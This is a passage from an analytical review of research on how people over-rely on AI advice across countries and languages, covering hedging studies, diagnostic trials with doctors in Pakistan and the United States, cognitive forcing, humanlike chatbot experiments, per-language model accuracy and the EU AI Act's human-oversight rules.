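| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
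| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Hedges reduced over-reliance and somewhat increased under-reliance. The net effect was beneficial because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right on 80% of the questions and people had reacted the same way, a first-person hedge would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and an impersonal one by about 6. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong would do better than one that hedged at random. Even with hedges, people did worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

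The participants were also an unusually select group of panel workers. Kim and colleagues first sought workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, then excluded 252 of 656 responses for poor quality. They warn that people in other cultures or using other languages may interpret uncertainty differently.

### Five languages, three groups of readers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, examined how AI models express confidence and how people respond. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Annotators recruited on Prolific sorted the phrases from one model, GPT-4o, as weak, moderate or strong. A program trained on their judgments sorted the rest.

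The models broadly followed each language's norms for expressing confidence. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German and 80% of its Mandarin. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15–18% in the other languages, partly because it made more mistakes in those languages overall. Across all five languages, the error rate for strongly worded answers was about 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger of two Llama models from Meta and 49% for the smaller.

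These models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the error rates are out of date. The error rates also describe an artificial situation. GPT-4o often did not follow the instruction to express confidence, and Rathi and colleagues dropped those answers, which made up 71% of its English answers but only 11% of its French ones.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French on Prolific, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. They excluded anyone who reported less than advanced proficiency. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced so few weak phrases in it. They did not report where the participants lived.

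Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", they saw the beginning of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer itself. They then chose between using the AI's response and looking up the answer later, with little information besides the response's wording.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often confident wording would mislead people:

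risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% | Not tested |
| Risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% | Not tested |

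The risk in Japanese is almost 1.6 times the risk in English. The model accounts for more of this difference than the readers do, since GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese and people relied on them 1.19 times as often. The calculation also assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. Participants in this experiment had no way to tell them apart, but someone who sees the whole of a wrong answer may notice that it is absurd.

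The most important comparison for hedging is between the same person's choices in two languages, because it rules out differences in income, schooling or experience with AI, which complicate most comparisons between countries. People reacted to weak and moderate phrases in French and German much as they did in English, though German speakers relied somewhat less on strong phrases in German than in English. In Japanese, people relied more on the AI at every level of confidence, including when it hedged, so GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese protected them less than an English speaker might expect.

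The Japanese result calls for caution because different annotators judged each language, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. The most common "weak" phrases in Japanese include *X da to omou*, roughly "I think it's X", while the French equivalent, *je pense que c'est X*, counted as moderate. The weak Japanese phrases may therefore not have expressed the same degree of doubt as weak phrases in other languages. Trust questionnaires have the same problem, since a rating of 2 in one language may not match a 2 in another.

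The other limitation is the sample. Each person saw only five weak phrases per language, and "advanced" speakers of Japanese could include people who learned it as adults and miss some of its nuances. People in Japan who speak only Japanese might take hedges either more or less seriously than the participants did.

### Why a translated hedge may not work

A hedge is informative only if people use it more when they are unsure. Suppose that in two countries people are unsure of 20 answers in every 100. In country A, they hedge 60% of the answers they are unsure of and 10% of the others, so they are unsure of 12 of their 20 hedged answers. In country B, where people routinely hedge to be polite, they hedge 90% of the answers they are unsure of and 60% of the others, so they are unsure of 18 of their 66 hedged answers.

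| | Hedged answers | Hedged and really unsure | Chance that a hedge means doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Country B | 66 | 18 | 27% |

People in country B would have good reason to pay less attention to one another's hedges. If they do the same with an AI that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong, they will miss its warnings. Rathi and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in Japanese, because earlier research found that Japanese speakers use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" by default. Peters and Carman also cite research in which East Asian participants preferred indirect recommendations, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", to direct ones, such as "Drink water". A reader used to that style could take "may" as a sign of politeness rather than uncertainty.

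Grammar can also make hedges hard to translate. Kim and colleagues compared hedges with and without "I", but Japanese speakers usually leave the pronoun out. *X da to omou*, for example, has a verb meaning "think" but no stated subject. A translator would have to choose between an ordinary sentence without "I" and a slightly odd one with it, and the oddness could itself attract attention.

People also have to guess why an AI is hedging. Most of the American participants who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to find a clear answer, which is a good reason to check what it said. A few thought it was avoiding legal liability or trying to seem human. These more cynical interpretations might be common where people are used to official advice full of disclaimers, and hedges would then do little to make them check.

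The two experiments can't show how much of the American effect would persist in translation, because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues recorded final answers to medical questions, while Rathi and colleagues recorded willingness to use an unseen answer. Repeating the medical experiment in Japanese would help. One group would see a literal translation of "I'm not sure, but" and another would see a phrase that Japanese readers consider equally doubtful. If only the second phrase reduced over-reliance, the literal translation would be the problem.

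A literal translation may occasionally convey uncertainty better than the original. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" in the jaundice app, *bhavishyavaanee*, also means "prophecy". One health worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one.

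## Training, nudges and humanlike design outside Western samples

A coloured light can show uncertainty without words that need translating, although the health workers in Uttar Pradesh often misread colours. Researchers in Lahore tested such a light with doctors in one of the few trials of a calibration intervention outside the West.

### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI. They diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could open a panel with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation. As in the earlier trial with 44 doctors, the researchers put serious errors into some of the recommendations, but this time every doctor received the same three wrong and three correct ones.

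One group saw only the recommendations. The other group's panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. This is a nudge, a prompt that steers people's choices without restricting them.

To choose the colour, the researchers asked three AI models how confident they were in the recommendation and averaged the answers. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the judges was the model that had supplied the advice. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests were 90%, the rule would work like this:

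| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 100%, 95%, 90% | 95% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 60% | 82% | Red |

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable.

According to a copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2026), doctors earned 18 points for naming the most accurate diagnosis as the most likely and 9 for naming a reasonable one. Each possible diagnosis, finding for or against it, and next step they listed earned at most one point. If each of the three diagnoses could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum was 30 points per patient. The nudge's gain of 7.6 percentage points would then equal about 14 points over six patients. If the whole gain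 came from the final diagnosis, that is roughly three more fully correct diagnoses for every four doctors.

### Wrong advice rejected or right advice accepted

The 7.6 points are an average over all six patients, and the trial's abstract does not separate the patients with wrong advice from those with right advice. Very different changes in behaviour could produce the same average. The last column of this table shows what each would mean in a clinic where only one recommendation in ten was wrong:

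| Possible change | Gain when advice is wrong | Gain when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average if 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors reject more wrong advice | 15.2 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Doctors accept more right advice | 0 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 13.7 |
| Both | 10 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Doctors reject more of everything | 20 | −4.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 |

The second possibility is unlikely. In the trial with 44 doctors, those who received only correct advice averaged 84.9%, so perfect answers would have added only about 15 points. If doctors in the new trial did about as well with correct advice, at least part of the improvement must have come from patients for whom the advice was wrong. The nudge may still have made doctors reject good recommendations too, as many warnings do. Orange lights could easily have this effect, since a recommendation turned orange if even one model was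 slightly unsure.

The researchers planned to compare results by colour, which would help if the colours matched the quality of the advice. But separate scores for right and wrong recommendations would answer the question directly.

The light also did more than remind doctors to be careful. If the three models recognized the planted errors, a red light marked the wrong recommendations, and a doctor could improve by distrusting anything red. A clinic might not get the same benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a model may easily detect a mistake it would never make. When a model makes its own mistakes, it may be confident in them, and other models may make the same ones. For patients, the most important test of the light would use ChatGPT's natural errors.

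Every doctor in the nudge group received both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped. No one has reported the same trial with American or European doctors, so there is no basis for saying that the nudge works better or worse in Pakistan.

### Trained doctors in Pakistan, untrained doctors in the United States

Pakistan and the United States can be compared on a simpler question, whether access to a language model improves diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly gave some of 60 Pakistani doctors access to GPT-4o, and 58 completed it. Goh and colleagues had done much the same with GPT-4 and 50 American doctors recruited through Stanford, the University of Virginia and a Boston teaching hospital. In *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar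 (2025) registered a marking scheme for the Pakistani trial that is almost identical to the American one.

| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November–December 2023 | December 2024–May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| AI training before the trial | None required | At least 10 hours |
| Time for up to six patients | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
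| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

Chance can't plausibly explain the contrast. The two effects are 25.5 points apart, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Doctors who had a model scored fairly similarly in the two trials. Among doctors without one, the Pakistani doctors scored much lower than the Americans, so they had much more room to improve. GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points above the Pakistani doctors who used it and 40 points above those who didn't have it. Access closed about 70% of that 40-point gap. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the American doctors without it, and access closed only about an eighth of that gap, though the uncertainty in the American result allows for as much as half.

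The low Pakistani score without AI does not show that Pakistani doctors are worse at diagnosis. One trial may have had harder cases or stricter markers. The Pakistani trial also accepted provisionally registered doctors, while just over half of the Americans were attending physicians, who have finished their specialist training. Scores without AI also depend on what else doctors can consult. The Americans could use any of their usual clinical resources, including UpToDate, a medical reference service. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning* mentions PubMed, a database of research papers, and Google for the Pakistani group.

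Training is another possible explanation. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the Pakistani trial, says the doctors completed 20 hours of training, including practice in recognizing when AI is wrong. They needed that skill because doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, apparently where it had missed warning signs or facts about the patient's situation. In the American trial, 29 of the 50 doctors used language models less than once a month or had never used one. Access raised scores by 5 points among the Americans with more experience of language models and lowered them by 0.5 points among the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

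LUMS concludes that training is essential, but the trial can't establish this because doctors with and without GPT-4o had taken the same training. The trial measured the effect of GPT-4o access on trained doctors, and untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

The third difference is the model. GPT-4o was newer, but it scored about 83%, below GPT-4's median of 92% in the American trial, so greater diagnostic skill is not an obvious explanation. GPT-4o could still have been easier to use well.

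With only two trials, all three explanations fit. They make different predictions about groups that nobody has tested in this way:

| If the cause is | Untrained Pakistani doctors with GPT-4o | Trained American doctors with GPT-4 | Untrained American doctors with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Small gain | Larger gain | Small gain |
| The doctors or their circumstances | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
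| The model | Large gain | Small gain | Larger gain |

The first column would matter most to a Pakistani hospital deciding whether to pay for a course or just for access to a model. The hospital could test what the course adds by giving all its doctors the same model and training a random half of them. It wouldn't need an American comparison group.

Even the American trial's lack of a clear benefit may be specific to its task. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested the same model on 92 American doctors, beginning in the same month. They decided on tests and treatment for five patients, and NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better.

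### Making people think first

Training happens before people see a particular piece of advice, while cognitive forcing interrupts them as they decide, so that they have to think about the problem before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 MTurk workers in the United States. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

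These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can infer that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

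The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly. One of them, having people answer before they see the advice, is also the usual procedure in experiments on appropriate reliance. Those experiments may therefore underestimate how often people follow bad advice from an ordinary chatbot, which gives its answer immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, but the evidence for this difference is thin. On the harder task, forcing raised accuracy when the advice was wrong by 9 points among people who enjoy thinking, which was statistically significant, and by 3 points among the others, which was not. The 6-point difference between these gains is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. For identifying the ingredient, the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points).

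Schooling may matter more, because forcing people to think draws on knowledge they already have. About 93% of participants who reported their education had attended or were attending college, and on the questions where the AI was wrong, participants could identify the right ingredient about half the time without AI. Someone who has no idea what is causing a rash gains little from writing down a guess before asking a chatbot.

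*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing as well as its draft. Asking them to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Participants thought it was more helpful to imagine how the result would change if a step were different, though this reduced over-reliance less.

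No published study seems to have tested cognitive forcing in a non-Western population. Horowitz and Kahn had people in China, Japan and South Korea answer before seeing advice, but their experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it couldn't measure the effect of answering first. Everyone in the Pakistani trials received AI-literacy training, and completed trials that compare trained with untrained people outside the West are hard to find.

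Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* describes a planned Chinese trial of 240 rural doctors, which had not begun recruiting by mid-July 2026. Some doctors will use DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, from the start. Others will submit their own answers after an hour and then have 30 minutes to revise them with the model's help. If the second group does better, the reason could be either thinking first or the extra half-hour. The plan also includes brief training in the model's limits and in checking its output.

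Lin and Yuan (2026) registered the other project, *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, in August. It gives village doctors both training and an AI app. Comparing their villages with villages that receive neither can show whether the combination works, but can't separate the effect of the training from that of the app.

### A more humanlike chatbot

Cognitive forcing limits over-reliance on an AI by making it slightly less pleasant to use. Companies often try to make chatbots more pleasant to use by giving them names, warmth and a casual manner. Critics worry that people will trust a humanlike system more than it deserves.

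*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* tested this in the most geographically varied set of experiments on the subject so far. Robin Schimmelpfennig led both this work and the critique of Many Labs 2. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They used languages including Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, although Nigerians used English. A survey company recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of the other countries.

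About 68% of participants found the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike. On a five-point scale, ratings averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers noticed this grouping after seeing the results. The grouping matches differences in wealth more closely than the division between Western and non-Western countries, and different habits in using rating scales could account for part of it. Ratings rose with cultural distance from the United States (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries, this correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.127).

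The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked what had made it seem human or not. They talked instead about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied.

The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two things:

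- **Design.** The more humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies.
- **Sociability.** The more sociable version expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style.

Each participant received one of the four combinations. Humanlike design alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.20 points, sociability alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), so the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. Neither made the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent.

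Participants then played a trust game in which they could send the AI up to 100 points, worth real money. People who had talked to the most humanlike chatbot sent almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). With about 600 people per version, the margin of error is about 0.11 standard deviations, so this is good evidence that the average effect was very small. The humanlike version did lead people to send more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations.

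The game is weaker evidence about reliance on AI. Participants learned that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, and knowing this might have made a warm manner matter less. They also never had to decide whether to accept an answer that could be wrong. Even if a humanlike chatbot does not persuade people to send it money, it might still make them check medical advice less carefully.

### Brazil, Japan and the average

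The researchers' main conclusion is that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. In Brazil, some humanlike versions raised self-reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design but not the sociability. The changes in trust came from questionnaires, not the trust game.

The paper describes these country results as exploratory and too weak for definitive conclusions, but its discussion relies heavily on them. It compares three humanlike versions of the chatbot with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect, about five of these would be statistically significant by chance. The paper also estimates the effects separately in each country, which does not test whether they differ between Brazil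 and Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only a large difference.

The same problem affects the humanlike ratings. According to the abstract, the design raised them "across all sampled countries", but the most humanlike version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. It may also have raised ratings in Egypt, India and Japan. The overall effect was about 0.32 standard deviations, and if it were the same in every country, samples of this size would be expected to produce a significant result in only three or four of the six.

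The experiment found no average effect on trust across the six countries, but trust could still have changed within some of them, because a rise in Brazil and an equal fall in Japan would cancel out. The result is therefore much better evidence about the six-country average than about whether the effect is absent everywhere or differs between countries.

Culture is only one possible reason for the contrast between Brazil and Japan, if the contrast is real. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity because they are familiar with humanlike machines, but they did not test this. The treatment may also have differed between languages. The chatbot's instructions were in English everywhere, and an informal tone in Japanese can mean dropping polite verb endings, which may sound rude from a stranger. Japanese participants could then have been reacting to rudeness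 that Brazilian participants did not encounter.

The study's researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem, so outsiders can't confirm what they had planned. All four worked at Google during the research, and the conclusion that humanlike design poses no uniform risk is convenient for a company that sells chatbots. However, the data and analysis code are public, so others can check the results.

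A follow-up could focus on the most interesting contrast, between Brazil and Japan, and use only the most and least humanlike chatbots. With 2,400 people divided between the two countries, researchers could reliably detect a difference between them as small as about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with a minimum of 0.56 in the original experiment. They could also have native speakers check the tone in both languages, and replace the trust game with questions the chatbot sometimes gets wrong.

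## What follows for AI systems used worldwide

Companies already offer chatbots in Brazil and Japan, whether or not anyone runs that follow-up. A common argument holds that they should learn more about the people who use them there:

1. Most evidence on how people rely on AI comes from narrow samples.
2. Users elsewhere may differ in ways that change the effects.
3. AI systems serve people everywhere.
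4. Developers therefore need evidence from the places they serve.

The audits support the claim about narrow samples, although China is well represented in research on trust, if not on reliance.

The claim that AI serves people everywhere is roughly true. Conversational AI has over a billion users, according to *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 58% of employees said they used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025. The share was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and about half in most North American and European countries. Yet Nigeria doesn't appear in the review of trust research that counted participants' countries.

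The survey probably overstates AI use in some of these places because it ran online, and the Nigerians who answered were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. In whole populations, as Stanford HAI also notes, AI use rises with national income per person. Both patterns can be true if office workers in Lagos use AI every day and most other Nigerians never do. Even a low rate of use can mean a lot of users in a large country. If only one Indian in 100 used AI, that would be about 14 million people, more than the population of Sweden.

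The weakest premise is that users elsewhere may differ in ways that change the effects, because that is true of almost any two groups. A difference justifies spending money on local research only if it is likely enough and large enough to change what the developer would do. The evidence for such differences is mixed. Health workers in Uttar Pradesh misread explanations that designers had thought were clear, and access to a language model helped Pakistani doctors far more than American ones, but neither result isolates the effect of country. Koreans and Americans reacted in broadly similar ways to a robot's apologies. It is hard to find clear evidence that the same warning improves calibration in one country and fails in another.

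### The case for one design everywhere

A developer could reasonably give everyone the same design, partly because local research is expensive. Testing five design features in 42 languages, with 400 people per experiment, would require 84,000 participants. At $30 each, they would cost about $2.5 million, and a new model might replace the old one before the work was finished.

Instead of testing everything everywhere, a company can begin with the languages in which its system makes the most mistakes and the uses in which mistakes do the most harm. In Kenya, for example, it only has to find out how often people accept wrong advice, which takes a few hundred participants. It doesn't have to prove that Kenyans differ from Americans, which takes thousands.

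Another objection is that local evidence encourages companies to stereotype people by nationality. The paper on the ten-country chatbot experiments recommends "culturally adaptive frameworks" over universal restrictions on humanlike AI. A company might respond by making its chatbot friendly in Brazil and formal in Japan, based on country results that the paper calls exploratory. Nationality is also a crude guide to individuals. In the first of those experiments, ratings of how human the chatbot seemed rose by about half a point between age 20 and the late forties, then declined. The gap between the two groups of countries was not much bigger, at 0.69 points.

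A company can test a product in a country without having to treat its citizens differently. If a warning confuses Hindi speakers, the company can rewrite it for everyone, and the new version may also help Americans who had trouble with the old one. But a single worldwide design isn't neutral if the company adjusted it until it worked for Americans.

Many Labs 2 suggests that many effects carry over from one population to another, so testing separately in every country may add little. It is less reassuring about people unlike anyone tested so far, such as first-time users who read with difficulty. A shared design that is checked with the users least like those already tested is therefore easier to defend than 42 separate designs or one that nobody has checked outside the United States.

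### The same users with a less accurate system

Both sides of this dispute focus on differences between users. But the calibration of trust also depends on the system, which can differ from place to place even if the users don't.

Suppose that users everywhere follow 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. The AI is right 90% of the time in language A and 70% of the time in language B. The number of errors people accept is:

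accepted errors = wrong answers × over-reliance rate

| Per 100 questions | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the AI | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong answers from the AI | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers accepted | 81 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 21 |
| All answers accepted | 88 | 84 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8% | 25% |

People in the two groups behave identically, and an experiment that gave both the same advice would correctly find no difference between them. Yet speakers of language B accept three times as many errors. To accept only 7, they would have to follow 23% of wrong advice instead of 70%. Few interventions reduce over-reliance by nearly that much. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, making people think first lowered it from 64% to 48%. Raising the AI's accuracy in language B to 90% would also reduce the accepted errors to 7, without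 changing anyone's behaviour.

The system's accuracy also affects whether a warning is worthwhile. Suppose that, in both languages, a warning reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow by 10 percentage points and the share of right advice they follow by 5 points. Suppose also that accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

| Per 100 questions | Language A | Language B |
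|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers accepted | 1 | 3 |
| More right answers rejected | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Net benefit | (2 × 1) − 4.5 = −2.5 | (2 × 3) − 3.5 = +2.5 |

The warning has the same effect on people's behaviour in both languages, but it does harm in language A and helps in language B. With these figures, it is worth showing only where the AI is right less than 80% of the time. So even if a researcher established that a treatment effect holds worldwide, it could still be wrong to recommend the treatment worldwide.

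The example assumes that people don't adapt to a less accurate system, but they might if they find out about its mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made the students they tested warier of a bad advisor. A cook soon learns that a recipe was wrong, but someone who asks about the deadline for an appeal may not learn that the answer was wrong until the deadline has passed. Misleadingly confident wording can make the problem worse, as Rathi and colleagues found in several languages.

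### How large are the accuracy gaps?

Current models are much better in less common languages than the 70% in the example might suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests the company ran before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September, includes two multilingual exams. The model averaged 94.0% on the first, which covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on the second, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages.

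A high average limits how low the worst languages can score. If no language scored above 96% on the 42-language exam, at most three could have scored as low as 70%. But an average can still hide differences that matter. Ten languages at 88% and 32 at 96% would also average about 94%. With the same over-reliance rate of 70%, people would accept 8.4 errors per 100 questions in the weaker languages and 2.8 in the others. That is again three times as many, because an eight-point gap near the top of the scale can triple the error rate, in this case from 4% to 12%.

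The risk of a wrong answer also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, averaged 89.0% on the 42-language exam, so it made nearly twice as many mistakes as Fable 5.1. People in two countries that share a language will therefore face different risks if most people in one use the weaker model and most in the other use the stronger one.

Exam scores are only a rough guide to the answers people get in daily life. Anthropic ran the model at its maximum effort setting, which many users won't have, and exam questions are carefully worded. A mother who types half in Chichewa and half in English about her baby's fever may get a worse answer than the scores suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that "output quality varies by language".

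### What laboratories report

None of the tests listed in the contents of Anthropic's card examines whether users accept the model's mistakes, in English or any other language. The card does cover whether the model invents facts or misleads users, but those tests don't measure what a person does with a wrong answer. The test of whether the model could run a campaign to influence people used simulated targets instead of real people.

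OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Its first nine sections cover subjects such as health, invented facts, alignment and resistance to misuse, with no heading on languages or user reliance. One heading covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases help find errors, but people can flag only the errors they notice, and over-reliance comes from the ones they miss. If Hindi speakers miss more errors than English speakers do, they will flag fewer, and the Hindi version will look better.

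Companies may test how much people rely on AI without describing the tests in system cards. They can run experiments abroad. For the first of the ten-country studies, Google researchers collected 1,100 conversations in nine languages in about seven weeks. They could have used much of the same setup to measure how often people accept planted errors.

Even a good test of reliance can go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic reports that its new model declines to answer factual questions less often than the previous version, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. People who had learned that the old model usually declined to answer rather than guess might trust the new one's guesses too much.

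### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

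Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's errors. Awareness alone may not be enough. In Pakistan, errors planted in AI output lowered the scores even of doctors trained to evaluate it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

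The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a photograph. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker accepted 70% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 49% of them. In practice, the two checkers are likely to make mistakes on the same faces, so the figure would be between 49% and 70%. To measure it, regulators would need to test checkers with planted false matches.

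The Act's data rules come closer to requiring local evidence. *Article 10* (European Commission) requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A company selling a diagnostic program in Portugal may therefore need data that reflect Portuguese patients, but it doesn't have to test whether Portuguese doctors accept the program's mistakes.

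None of these duties applies yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), legislators moved the date for the main group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and some systems for public authorities have until August 2030. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in writing technical standards to help companies comply. It also weakens a training duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

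The delay leaves time to make the rules more specific. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias and concludes that effective safeguards will require more research on how people interact with AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after release, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could include a question about how often users accept wrong output in each language. This would be useful even within the EU, which has 24 official languages.

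### What a developer can do

Developers can publish a model's accuracy in each language, instead of an average, without waiting for a law to require it. This is the easiest step, because anyone who has run a 42-language exam already has the figures. A clinic in Malawi could then see how often the model is wrong in Chichewa and decide whether to use it in English instead. But the clinic still wouldn't know how many of those mistakes its nurses would catch.

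A small reliance test could show that. For example, a developer might run the standard experiment with 200 people who resemble its intended users, giving each person 20 questions in their own language. The developer would plant errors in six of the 20 recommendations and give participants the correct answers as soon as the session ended. If people's over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average will have a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 50%.

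If the developer randomly assigned half of the 200 participants to see a warning, it could also estimate the warning's effect, though only to within about 8 points. The reweighting formula can correct for having too many frequent AI users, but not for leaving out people who have never used AI. The developer should therefore recruit some of them in person and read the questions aloud to anyone who has trouble reading.

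People who know they are being tested may check an AI's output more or less carefully than they do at home, so it helps to monitor real use. The law firm DLA Piper advises organizations to record and analyse cases in which people override an AI, and to look for patterns of disagreement. This is sensible, but the number of overrides alone can mislead. In the two-language example, users reject 12 recommendations per 100 in language A and 16 in language B. A manager who saw only these rates might conclude that users of language B were being suitably careful, when they were accepting three times as many errors as users of language A.

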